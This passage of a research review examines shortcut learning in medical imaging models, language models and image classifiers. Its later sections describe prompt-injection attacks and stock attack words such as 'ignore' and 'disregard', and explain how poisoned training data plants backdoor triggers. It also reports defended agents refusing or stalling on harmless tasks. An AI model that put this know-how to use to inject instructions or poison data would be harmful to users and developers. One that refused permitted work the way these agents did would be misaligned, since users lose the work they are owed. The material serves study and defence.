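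The researchers got their most direct evidence by swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image. The negative image's predicted chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's fell only slightly, to about 99%, so the marker had a strong effect but was not the only cue. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted chance of COVID-19.

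A model can score well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals too. If more men than women test positive at both the original and the new hospital, a model that uses sex will do better than chance at both. They therefore attributed only a minority of their models' performance to signs of the disease, although they inferred that share and did not measure it.

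### What current models encode and what they use

Both studies used networks that are small by current standards. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images and sometimes on the radiologists' reports. The model converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a small classifier can use to make many diagnoses.

These embeddings still contain information about where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared many such models and found that a linear classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, and the institution, out of 37, with 46.6%. But *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that identifying the scanner or hospital from an embedding does not show that a diagnosis depends on that information.

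Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured separately how well embeddings encode patient characteristics and how much linear diagnostic classifiers use them. They used 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. For each of 24 characteristics, they tested how well a linear classifier could predict it from the embedding. Then they subtracted the part of the embedding that the characteristic linearly predicts, retrained the diagnostic classifier and recorded the drop in AUC. Sex could be predicted with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018.

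The strength of a characteristic's correlation with the diagnosis in the data best predicted the drop, explaining about half of the variation. In the terms used for the toy datasets, predictivity mattered more than availability. However, the subtraction is only linear, and a small neural network could still predict sex from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.97. The test would not detect a diagnostic model that uses such remaining traces.

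A drop in AUC is also hard to interpret. Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid, so removing information about it may also remove real signs of disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, designed a test of whether the drop for age and sex comes from a shortcut or from this kind of overlap. The test pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years of theirs, then retrains the classifier on these pairs, where age and sex barely predict the diagnosis. If removing age and sex still lowers AUC, the disease and ageing must change the image in similar ways. If it doesn't, the original model was using age and sex as stand-ins for the disease.

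On chest X-rays, removing age and sex lowered AUC by between 0.013 and 0.026 before matching. After matching, the drop was within 0.001 of the drop expected from removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes. This held for RAD-DINO, a foundation model pretrained on chest X-rays, and for two pretrained on natural images. Sharma therefore classes the dependence on age and sex as a shortcut, though the test cannot detect shared biology that contributes less than 0.005 AUC. Doctors also take age into account, so whether the dependence counts as a shortcut depends on whether the designers wanted the model to read the image alone.

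Fine-tuning can strengthen such a shortcut without changing the test score. Sharma found this on a small set of eye photographs in which the glaucoma patients were older than the healthy people. Fine-tuning left the AUC unchanged but nearly doubled how closely the glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes.

Signs of medical treatment may be a more serious problem than age or sex. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain. A model that relies on the drain recognises patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed and may miss the rest. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models pretrained to match X-rays with text. Five detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a precision-recall measure adjusted for how common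 the disease is. The sixth did no better than guessing on pneumothorax in another dataset. The drain may not explain the whole gap, because the size of the pneumothorax may also have differed between patients with and without drains.

General-purpose models can use similar cues. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers prompted a model that handles both images and text to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

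A model that learns to predict many diseases at once can also use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another, because sick patients often have several. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray while keeping the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. When the researchers gave the edited images to four existing models, adding a single finding changed the models' predictions for the others. For example, adding a lung mass raised the scores of Ark+, a foundation model, for every tested finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of this increase was legitimate, because the editor often enlarged the heart when asked for something else. Ark+ still used such shortcuts the least of the four models.

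Some models now lose little performance at new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from 2025, includes a chest CT model whose AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 at an outside site, and a prostate MRI product whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. The review covers only six studies, and a model with a small drop may still use shortcuts that work equally well at both sites.

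### Looking for a shortcut nobody planted

Developers can check the data before training a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free tool that summarises large X-ray collections and picks out images for a person to check. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same property to do so.

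The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets that medical professionals curated. One of those three was BIMCV, a Spanish COVID-19 collection. DeGrave and colleagues had found shortcuts after combining a version of it with negative images from elsewhere. Both results can be true, because a detective tests only for the property it was built to find, and only in the dataset it is given.

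Other methods start with a trained model. Each saliency map covers only one image, so a developer may have to look through hundreds to notice a pattern. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) clusters the maps so that each cluster represents a different kind of shortcut. In chest X-rays, the regions associated with the shortcuts lay outside the lungs, while those associated with the diagnosis mostly overlapped the lungs. Location is an imperfect guide, however, because age affects the whole image and a scanner's contrast settings change the lungs along with everything else.

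Editing an image gives stronger evidence than a map because it shows how the model responds when the suspected cue changes. But someone must first suspect the cue, and the edit must not change anything else. A developer can use maps and dataset checks to identify possible cues, then edit images to test them.

### Waterbirds

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to train the model not to use it. Researchers often compare methods for doing this on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper as their hair-colour experiment. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa's team cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, so they planned the background shortcut, although it imitates a real pattern. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups.

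| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images, so a model that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the two small groups where they don't match. In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on each background.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 97.0% (weighting the groups by their share of the training data) and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%. The network had learned something about birds, but it still misclassified more than a third of the worst group because of the background.

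### Giving the small groups more weight

The simplest repair, reweighting, scales each example's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land (3,498 divided by 56), and all four groups have the same total weight. The background rule gets half of the weighted examples right, which is no better than guessing.

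The importance weights lose much of their effect if training continues until the network fits every example, as Byrd and Lipton (2019) observed in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* This is probably because weighting an example more heavily, like duplicating images in the toy datasets, does not change the maximum-margin solution. Developers therefore stop training early or use strong weight decay.

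Researchers can also discard images until the groups are equal. In Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the 4,795 images. Even so, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2022) that this kind of balancing often does about as well as more complicated methods.

### Training for the worst group

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance, but a small group is not always a difficult one. Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

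min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats two steps. First, it multiplies each weight by e^(η·L_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Then it takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Suppose the four groups start with weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.1, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.2. With η = 1, the new weights are 0.11, 0.25, 0.51 and 0.13, so the group with the highest loss now has about half of the total weight. Real training uses a much smaller η, so the weights shift gradually. When the worst group improves, another group can become the worst.

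Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training images. The network can fit each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land without learning what waterbirds look like. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so group DRO has no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needed strong weight decay or early stopping to work well. They also added to each group's loss a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the group's size, because accuracy on a small training group is a less reliable guide to accuracy on new images. The penalty is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. In one comparison, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

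### Retraining only the last layer

Both methods are based on the assumption that the network must learn differently from the start. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this assumption in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). An image network's earlier layers compute a list of features from the picture (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50), and its last layer is a linear classifier that works on that list.

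Their procedure trains the whole network in the ordinary way, without removing the shortcut. It then freezes every layer except the last, discards the last layer's weights, and fits a new last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. The benchmark's validation set can supply these images because it has at least 133 in every group.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
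|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Reweighted groups (Sagawa and colleagues) | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| New last layer on balanced data (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The two ordinary networks differ by 11 points in the worst group, so small differences between the teams' results mean little. The comparison also slightly favours the new last layer, because it trains on about 133 extra images of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set contains. Even so, the size of the improvement shows that the frozen layers' features already contained enough information to recognise the birds, because a new last layer can only recombine those features. The original last layer had given that information too little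 weight compared with the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked this in another way, by showing ordinarily trained networks birds with the background removed. The networks recognised them about as well as networks that had trained only on such pictures. This is the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found for sex in chest X-rays, where the embeddings contained a characteristic that the diagnoses hardly used. On Waterbirds, the feature that the network contains but underuses is the one its designers wanted. (The distinction also matters for people who try to recover useful features from data altered to prevent learning.)

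The finding may depend on pretraining. ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, a photograph collection that includes many kinds of birds, so training on Waterbirds may only have preserved features the network had already learned. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that architecture and pretraining strongly affected the quality of the features, while methods such as group DRO improved it little over ordinary training. With a stronger pretrained network and a new last layer, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds.

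A new last layer may not help some networks, like the one in Shah and colleagues' proof, which barely learned the complex feature. It could in principle help in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations by relying on the neurons that had learned the intended rule.

### The need for group labels

All three repairs require someone to record the background of each image, at least in a balanced held-out set, so someone must already know about the shortcut. A developer at Mount Sinai could have grouped patients by department, but would have had no reason to before noticing the inverted images.

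Group labels also become impractical as the number of suspected shortcuts grows. With two classes and ten yes-or-no cues, such as the presence of a drain or a particular marker, there are 2,048 groups. A dataset the size of Waterbirds would average about two images per group.

The early COVID-19 datasets present a harder problem. Every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another, so two of the groups were empty. That left no examples from those groups to reweight and no way to build a balanced set for training the last layer. In the Physics World interview *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every participating hospital contribute both positive and negative images. They found that changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the network.

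Several methods need fewer group labels. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a network briefly, gave more weight to the examples it got wrong, and trained again. This works because a network that learns the background first mostly misclassifies birds on the wrong background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 86.7%. The researchers still used group labels on the validation set to choose the training settings, and the method can give extra weight to mislabeled examples.

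Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, use no group labels. Their datasets include classes with few examples, often in similar surroundings, such as speedboats that always appear on the sea. During training, their method pushes the saliency maps of rare classes towards maps computed for similar common classes. This improved accuracy on several benchmarks, but the method assumes that a compact, connected map shows the object, and a compact shortcut such as a hospital's metal token would also produce such a map.

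*Change Is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 of these methods on 12 datasets. The methods improved on ordinary training when the problem was a spurious correlation or an imbalance between classes, but not when the test data contained groups that were missing from the training data. Choosing among trained models by their accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well, and it requires no group labels.

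Image editing can supply the missing examples. Cooke and colleagues trained a model on NIH X-rays and on copies edited to add a single disease. Its AUC on new NIH images was higher for all six diseases than that of a model trained only on the real images. For fluid in the lungs, it rose from 0.766 to 0.901. The gains were smaller at outside hospitals. In a Spanish collection, the AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.796 for fluid in the lungs and fell slightly for lung masses, and Ark+, which had trained on much more real data, did better on most diseases. Because each edited image had only one added disease, the model also learned a new shortcut, treating one disease as evidence against the others.

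## Language models that react to phrasing instead of meaning

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) that inference models relied on word overlap, answering yes when the second sentence reused the words of the first. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" share every word, but the first does not imply the second. In the training data, sentence pairs with high overlap usually were implications, so the shortcut failed only on test pairs the researchers wrote to break it.

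A model can do fairly well without the first sentence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small language model scored 89.4% on a standard inference dataset with both sentences and 61.6% with only the second. Guessing would score 33.3%. As with the chest X-rays that revealed their hospital, this shows that the data contain a shortcut, but it does not show how much the model given both sentences uses it.

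### Sentence structure as a sign of the subject

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large language models associate the structure of a sentence with its subject matter. It describes structure by a syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech. In its opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same template.

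To control the link, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as the country a city is in or the genre of a book. Each kind of fact had its own template, which stated in neutral terms that two things were related. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models, and tested each model on the same kinds of fact, using either the usual template or one that belonged to a different subject. The table shows accuracy with the usual template, then with the other one, for the versions of OLMo 2 that had already received instruction training.

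| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Words of opposite meaning | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |

In the first three rows, separating structure from subject lowered performance by 37 to 54 percentage points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Reversing the meaning of the words made almost no difference as long as the template was the usual one.

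The sentences in the last row followed the template but used random words, and accuracy was low, so the models were not relying on parts of speech alone. They seem to have needed a fluent sentence of a familiar kind. The training set also encouraged the models to use structure, because all the templates meant roughly the same thing. Apart from the names in it, a sentence's form was the only sign of which kind of fact it was about. The experiment shows that models learn a link between form and kind of fact when it is in their data, but it doesn't measure how strong that link is in ordinary data.

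Shaib and colleagues tested models on ordinary data from FlanV2, a public collection of tasks written in fixed templates. For each input, they separated the templates that led a model to a correct answer from those that led to a wrong one, then reworded both groups with synonyms. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo 2 scored 85% on the first group and 48% on the second, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Some of this gap comes from the sorting, because a model that gets a question wrong for any reason will probably get a close rewording wrong too. Of the models tested, only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks.

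Shaib and colleagues found that the same link between phrasing and subject can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. It can also interfere with other safeguards. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes fine-tuning on data that linked a particular question phrasing to a particular profession. The stronger the link, the worse most methods for detecting a model's false answers performed.

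### Why training against attacks rewards surface cues

Many language models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email, file systems and web browsers. Agents read text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it, such as a line in a web page telling the agent to send its user's passwords somewhere. This is called prompt injection. One defence is a filter, a separate classifier that blocks suspicious text before it reaches the model. Another is to fine-tune the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

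Developers train a filter on texts labelled "attack" or "harmless". Suppose there are 500 of each, and the word "ignore" appears in 475 attacks and 5 harmless texts. A filter that checks only for this word classifies 970 of the 1,000 texts correctly. The labels do not record why a text is an attack, so training puts little pressure on the filter to learn anything else.

Developers could make the word rule less accurate by adding contrasting examples, such as 200 harmless texts that contain the word, like a manual explaining how to ignore spaces when comparing two files, and 200 attacks that avoid it. The rule would get all 400 wrong, so its accuracy would fall to 970 out of 1,400, or 69%. A filter that recognised what a text was meant to make the model do would still classify all 1,400 correctly.

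Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the problem with an inequality:

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

Here x is the text, z is its label, and φ(x) is a surface feature, such as a word or a position. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality cannot literally hold for correctly labelled data, because the intent then determines the label and no other feature can be more informative. The toy datasets suggest a better account, in which the surface feature is almost as predictive as the intent and much more available.

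Fine-tuned defences can have the same problem without any such labels. Two of the best known are StruQ, which marks off trusted instructions from untrusted data and trains the model to follow only the former, and SecAlign, which uses pairs of answers. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, explain how the second one works. Each training input x contains a trusted instruction and some data with another instruction inserted. The preferred answer, y₁, carries out the trusted instruction, and the rejected answer, y₂, carries out the inserted one. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), as in the two-number example, but the margin is now

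m = β·[log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))]

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before fine-tuning and β is a constant. Any rule that picks out the trusted instruction in the training data will lower this loss. SecAlign nearly always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so "ignore the last instruction" was one such rule.

### Refusals that depend on position and vocabulary

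Li and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Mistral, two open language models, with and without these defences. To test whether a question's position mattered, they put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. The table shows the share of questions left unanswered on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
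| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues call these outputs refusals, but their count includes any output in which they could not find an answer. A more serious problem is that the Llama prompt put the second question in the slot for untrusted data, where the defence is supposed to make the model ignore instructions, so the questions differed in more than position. The model should still have answered both, because a trusted message had asked it to. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same block, which makes its results better evidence of a position effect.

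The rows for undefended models may also come from single-question prompts, which would make them a poor baseline. In a follow-up test that avoids this problem, Li and colleagues gave Mistral five questions at once. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

Their test of vocabulary used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks. The largest effects were in filters, not in fine-tuned models. ProtectAI's filter blocked 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9% of those with the attack words, and Lakera's blocked 9.1% and 58.5%. None of the four defended language models flagged more than 16% of the prompts with attack words, and Mistral with SecAlign flagged none. (For this test, the researchers asked the language models to judge whether each prompt was an attack,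 which is not how they would normally be used.)

The two sets of prompts differed in more than the trigger words, so Li and colleagues also removed those words and ran the filters again. ProtectAI's false alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, which is good evidence that the words caused many of its false alarms. Lakera's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so most of its false alarms had some other cause. The words became triggers because people who write attacks tend to use them, whereas in a text backdoor someone plants the trigger words.

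Li and colleagues also report that the defences generalise poorly to unfamiliar topics, but this is their weakest result. They measured a drop in accuracy on exam questions without comparing it with the drop on familiar topics. Most of their accuracies also almost exactly match the averages from the two-question test, so they may reflect the effect of position again.

### Agents that fail before they read anything

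In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), Li and Zhao tested defended models as agents on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering office work, banking, travel and messaging. They report that defended agents failed at the first step on 47–77% of tasks, compared with about 3% for undefended ones. At that point, the agent had seen only its instructions and the task. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, for example, Llama 3 with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so.

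| Model | Defence | First step refused | First step unusable | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | None | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

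The headline range leaves out Meta SecAlign, Chen and colleagues' revised defence, which failed at the first step on only 5.2% of tasks. The last column also does not fit well with the others. Li and Zhao argue that a first-step failure usually leads to repeated failures until the agent runs out of its ten steps. But Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks and still completed 80%, so it must have recovered from most of those failures. "Completed" may not mean "correct" either. In every row, the tasks that were not completed are exactly those that ran out of steps, so if "completed" meant "correct", no agent ever finished with a wrong answer.

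Li and Zhao attribute the failures to shortcut learning. They argue mainly that an agent cannot be reacting to hidden instructions at the first step, because it has not read any outside text yet. This shows that the training itself changed how the models behave on harmless tasks, but not that a surface cue is responsible, since a model that had learned only to react to attack words should behave normally when there are none.

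Other explanations fit the first-step failures at least as well. StruQ's failures were mostly malformed commands, as one might expect if fine-tuning on simple question-and-answer data had damaged the model's ability to use tools. Li and Zhao ruled out the simplest version of this explanation by removing StruQ's formatting tags before reading the commands. SecAlign's failures were explicit refusals. In the sample of its training data that Li and Zhao give, the preferred answer refuses to follow instructions found in a file, whereas in the recipe that Chen and colleagues describe, the preferred answer completes the trusted task. Training a model to refuse could make it refuse more often without any shortcut.

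Li and Zhao also tested the defences on 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts. Llama 3 refused 82.7% of the attacks without a defence, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. Li and Zhao had chosen 160 of the attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended one did not, and the other 129 because they got past several defences. The figures therefore do not mean that the defences make models less safe in general.

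The harmless texts came from a similar selection, but refusals still varied with the topic. SecAlign's version of Llama 3 refused 1 of 30 texts that used words like "override" in a general context and 14 of 31 that used them in a discussion of security. It seems to have reacted to the combination of vocabulary and topic rather than to intent.

### Testing the cause by changing the training

The strongest evidence that a shortcut causes some of these failures comes from Chen and colleagues, who changed the suspected cue and kept the rest of the training the same. They suspected that SecAlign had taught models to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's prompt, that is often the user's request, because it follows a system message with its own instructions. A defended version of Llama 3.3 70B returned an empty answer when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

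Chen and colleagues therefore moved the inserted instruction to the start of the data in 45% of the training examples and kept it at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% were attacks that imitate an earlier exchange, which have to come at the end. The researchers also varied the source of the training answers, since SecAlign had used answers from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model.

| Position of inserted instructions | Source of training answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
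|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| End only | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% |
| Start or end | The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| Start or end | text-davinci-003 | 15.5% | 0% |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the position varied during training. Varying it raised the completion rate by 69 points but also slightly raised the attack success rate. A model trained on varied positions but with the old answers (fourth row) did no better than one with the shortcut, so the shortcut was not the only problem.

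The size of the improvement calls for some caution, because Llama 3.3 did much better with the repaired defence than with no defence. Chen and colleagues could not fully explain this, and it happened only with that model. Other models performed about as well with the repaired defence as without it. Qwen3.6-27B, for instance, completed 89.7% of tasks without the defence and 87.6% with it.

A model trained this way could learn to ignore instructions at the start or end of a text but still obey those in the middle. To test this, the researchers scattered 2 to 10 instructions through each of about 11,000 news articles. The attacks succeeded 52.9% of the time on the undefended model and never on the repaired one. The repaired model is still vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. A method that uses the model's gradients to search for effective wording succeeded in 47.1% of cases on one benchmark.

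In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also changed the suspected cues to test their effect. They trained Llama 3 on about 2,300 harmless examples to treat the system message as instructions and the user's message as data. None of the examples contained attacks, so the model could not pass a test by memorising what attacks look like. After training, it resisted 90% of the attacks in one test set but only 33% in two others.

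When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's outputs hardly changed. The model was identifying instructions by the type of task, such as checking grammar, rather than by which message they were in. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with answers that followed the new system message, raised the two scores from 33% each to 96% and 72%.

The retrained model had a different shortcut. It gave priority to whatever came closest to the start of the text, so adding a few general sentences before the main instruction made it much easier to attack. To rule out the content of those sentences as the cause, Wang and colleagues left the words alone and changed only the position numbers that mark where each piece of text is. As the main instruction's numbers moved away from the start, the model gradually stopped following it. This is direct evidence that the model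 was relying on distance from the start.

To fix this, they fine-tuned the models with a gap of 256 or 512 between the last position number in the system message and the first in the user's message, which made each word's source clearer. With the original training data, one of Llama's two 33% scores rose to 62%, but the other rose only to 37%, and the 90% score fell to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. The method also reduced the effect of distance from the start in both Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2.

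### When contrasting examples do not carry over

Adding contrasting examples worked for Wang and colleagues until another shortcut appeared. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark for causal reasoning, ran into a similar problem. It arranged its questions so that similar wording would point to the wrong answer, but models could still exploit patterns of phrasing, so it added a second way of asking each question to balance these patterns out.

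In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier to detect prompt injection, using DeBERTa, a language model for analysing text. The classifier wrongly blocked only 1.2% of harmless texts that resembled its training data. But on harmless prompts about security and related topics, it blocked 31.4% of those from public collections and 48.1% of those the researchers wrote to look like attacks.

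Retraining the filter with 419 added harmless lookalikes cut its false alarm rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on the researchers' own prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A smaller classifier's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the researchers' prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. Varying the number of lookalikes from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. The filters may have learned to recognise the style of the added examples, which would be another shortcut.

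Changing the filter's blocking threshold did not solve the problem either, because many harmless prompts scored close to real attacks. Shire and Kim could see why in a simpler filter that adds up a weight for each word. Words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "system" counted towards an attack, but they are also common in harmless discussions of security. Shire and Kim could not read the neural filters' weights this way, so they only hypothesize that those filters learned shortcuts. They also did not test lookalikes from the public collections, which might have reduced the remaining false alarms.

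## Backdoored image classifiers

An attacker who can alter a small part of the training data can choose a shortcut for the network to learn. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first paper on backdoors in image classifiers, showed this using a small visual mark as the trigger. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the resulting models did well on ordinary test images but misclassified marked ones, for instance by misreading a stop sign. The backdoor could survive retraining for a new task, which matters because many developers start from a model that somebody else trained.

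*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. The last column of the table shows the share of marked test images that the network still classified correctly, so a low figure means the attack succeeded. A network that put every marked image in the attacker's class would score about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to that class.

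| Attack | Training images poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on marked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, first version | 1.5% | 86.6% | 19.9% |
| Changed labels, first version | 5% | 86.7% | 12.9% |
| Changed labels, second version | 1.5% | 86.4% | 49.6% |
| Changed labels, second version | 5% | 86.2% | 10.7% |
| Correct labels, distorted images | 1.5% | 86.9% | 75.6% |
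| Correct labels, distorted images | 5% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Correct labels, undistorted images | 5% | 86.9% | 71.7% |
| Correct labels, undistorted images | 10% | 87.0% | 52.1% |

The strongest attack caused the classifier to misclassify almost all marked images that didn't belong to the attacker's class. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within one percentage point of 87% throughout.

### Why the network keeps both rules

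To see how this happens, suppose a linear classifier like the one in the toy datasets has to tell horses (+1) from dogs (−1). The first feature is +1 for a horse and −1 for a dog, and the second is 1 if the picture has the mark and 0 otherwise. Of every 100 training examples, 99 are unmarked and correctly labeled, and one is a marked horse labeled "dog".

As before, each example moves the weights in the direction y·x, and examples that the classifier gets wrong move them most. For ordinary examples y·x is (1, 0), so they raise the first weight and never change the second. For the marked horses it is (−1, −1), so they lower both weights. Ordinary examples outnumber the marked horses 99 to 1 and keep the first weight positive, while the second weight falls until its magnitude exceeds the first's. The classifier then calls marked horses dogs.

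With a step size of 0.1, this takes a little over 6,000 steps. If the mark has a value of 10 instead of 1, the classifier gets the marked horses "right" after a single step, though only just. The feature's size counts twice, as before, so the mark's effect on the score initially grows 100 times as fast. (Some defences look for training examples that a network learns unusually quickly.)

More training does not remove this shortcut. In the earlier example, the maximum-margin solution did not use the larger feature because the other one predicted every label. Here, neither feature predicts every label by itself. The maximum-margin weights are 1 for the animal and −2 for the mark, so training approaches a classifier that uses both.

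The same reasoning explains why changing the labels makes an attack much stronger. If a marked picture already shows an animal of the attacker's class, the ordinary rule gives the right answer, so the loss is small and training does little to make the network use the mark. Attackers who keep the correct labels, so that a person checking the data sees nothing wrong, can distort the images to make the ordinary features less useful. In the table, with 5% of images poisoned, distortion lowered accuracy on marked images from 71.7% to 41.9%, but changing the labels was still far more effective.

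### How strong the trigger has to be

An attacker wants to poison few examples and use a faint trigger, because both make the attack harder to detect. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate the tradeoff between the number of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger.

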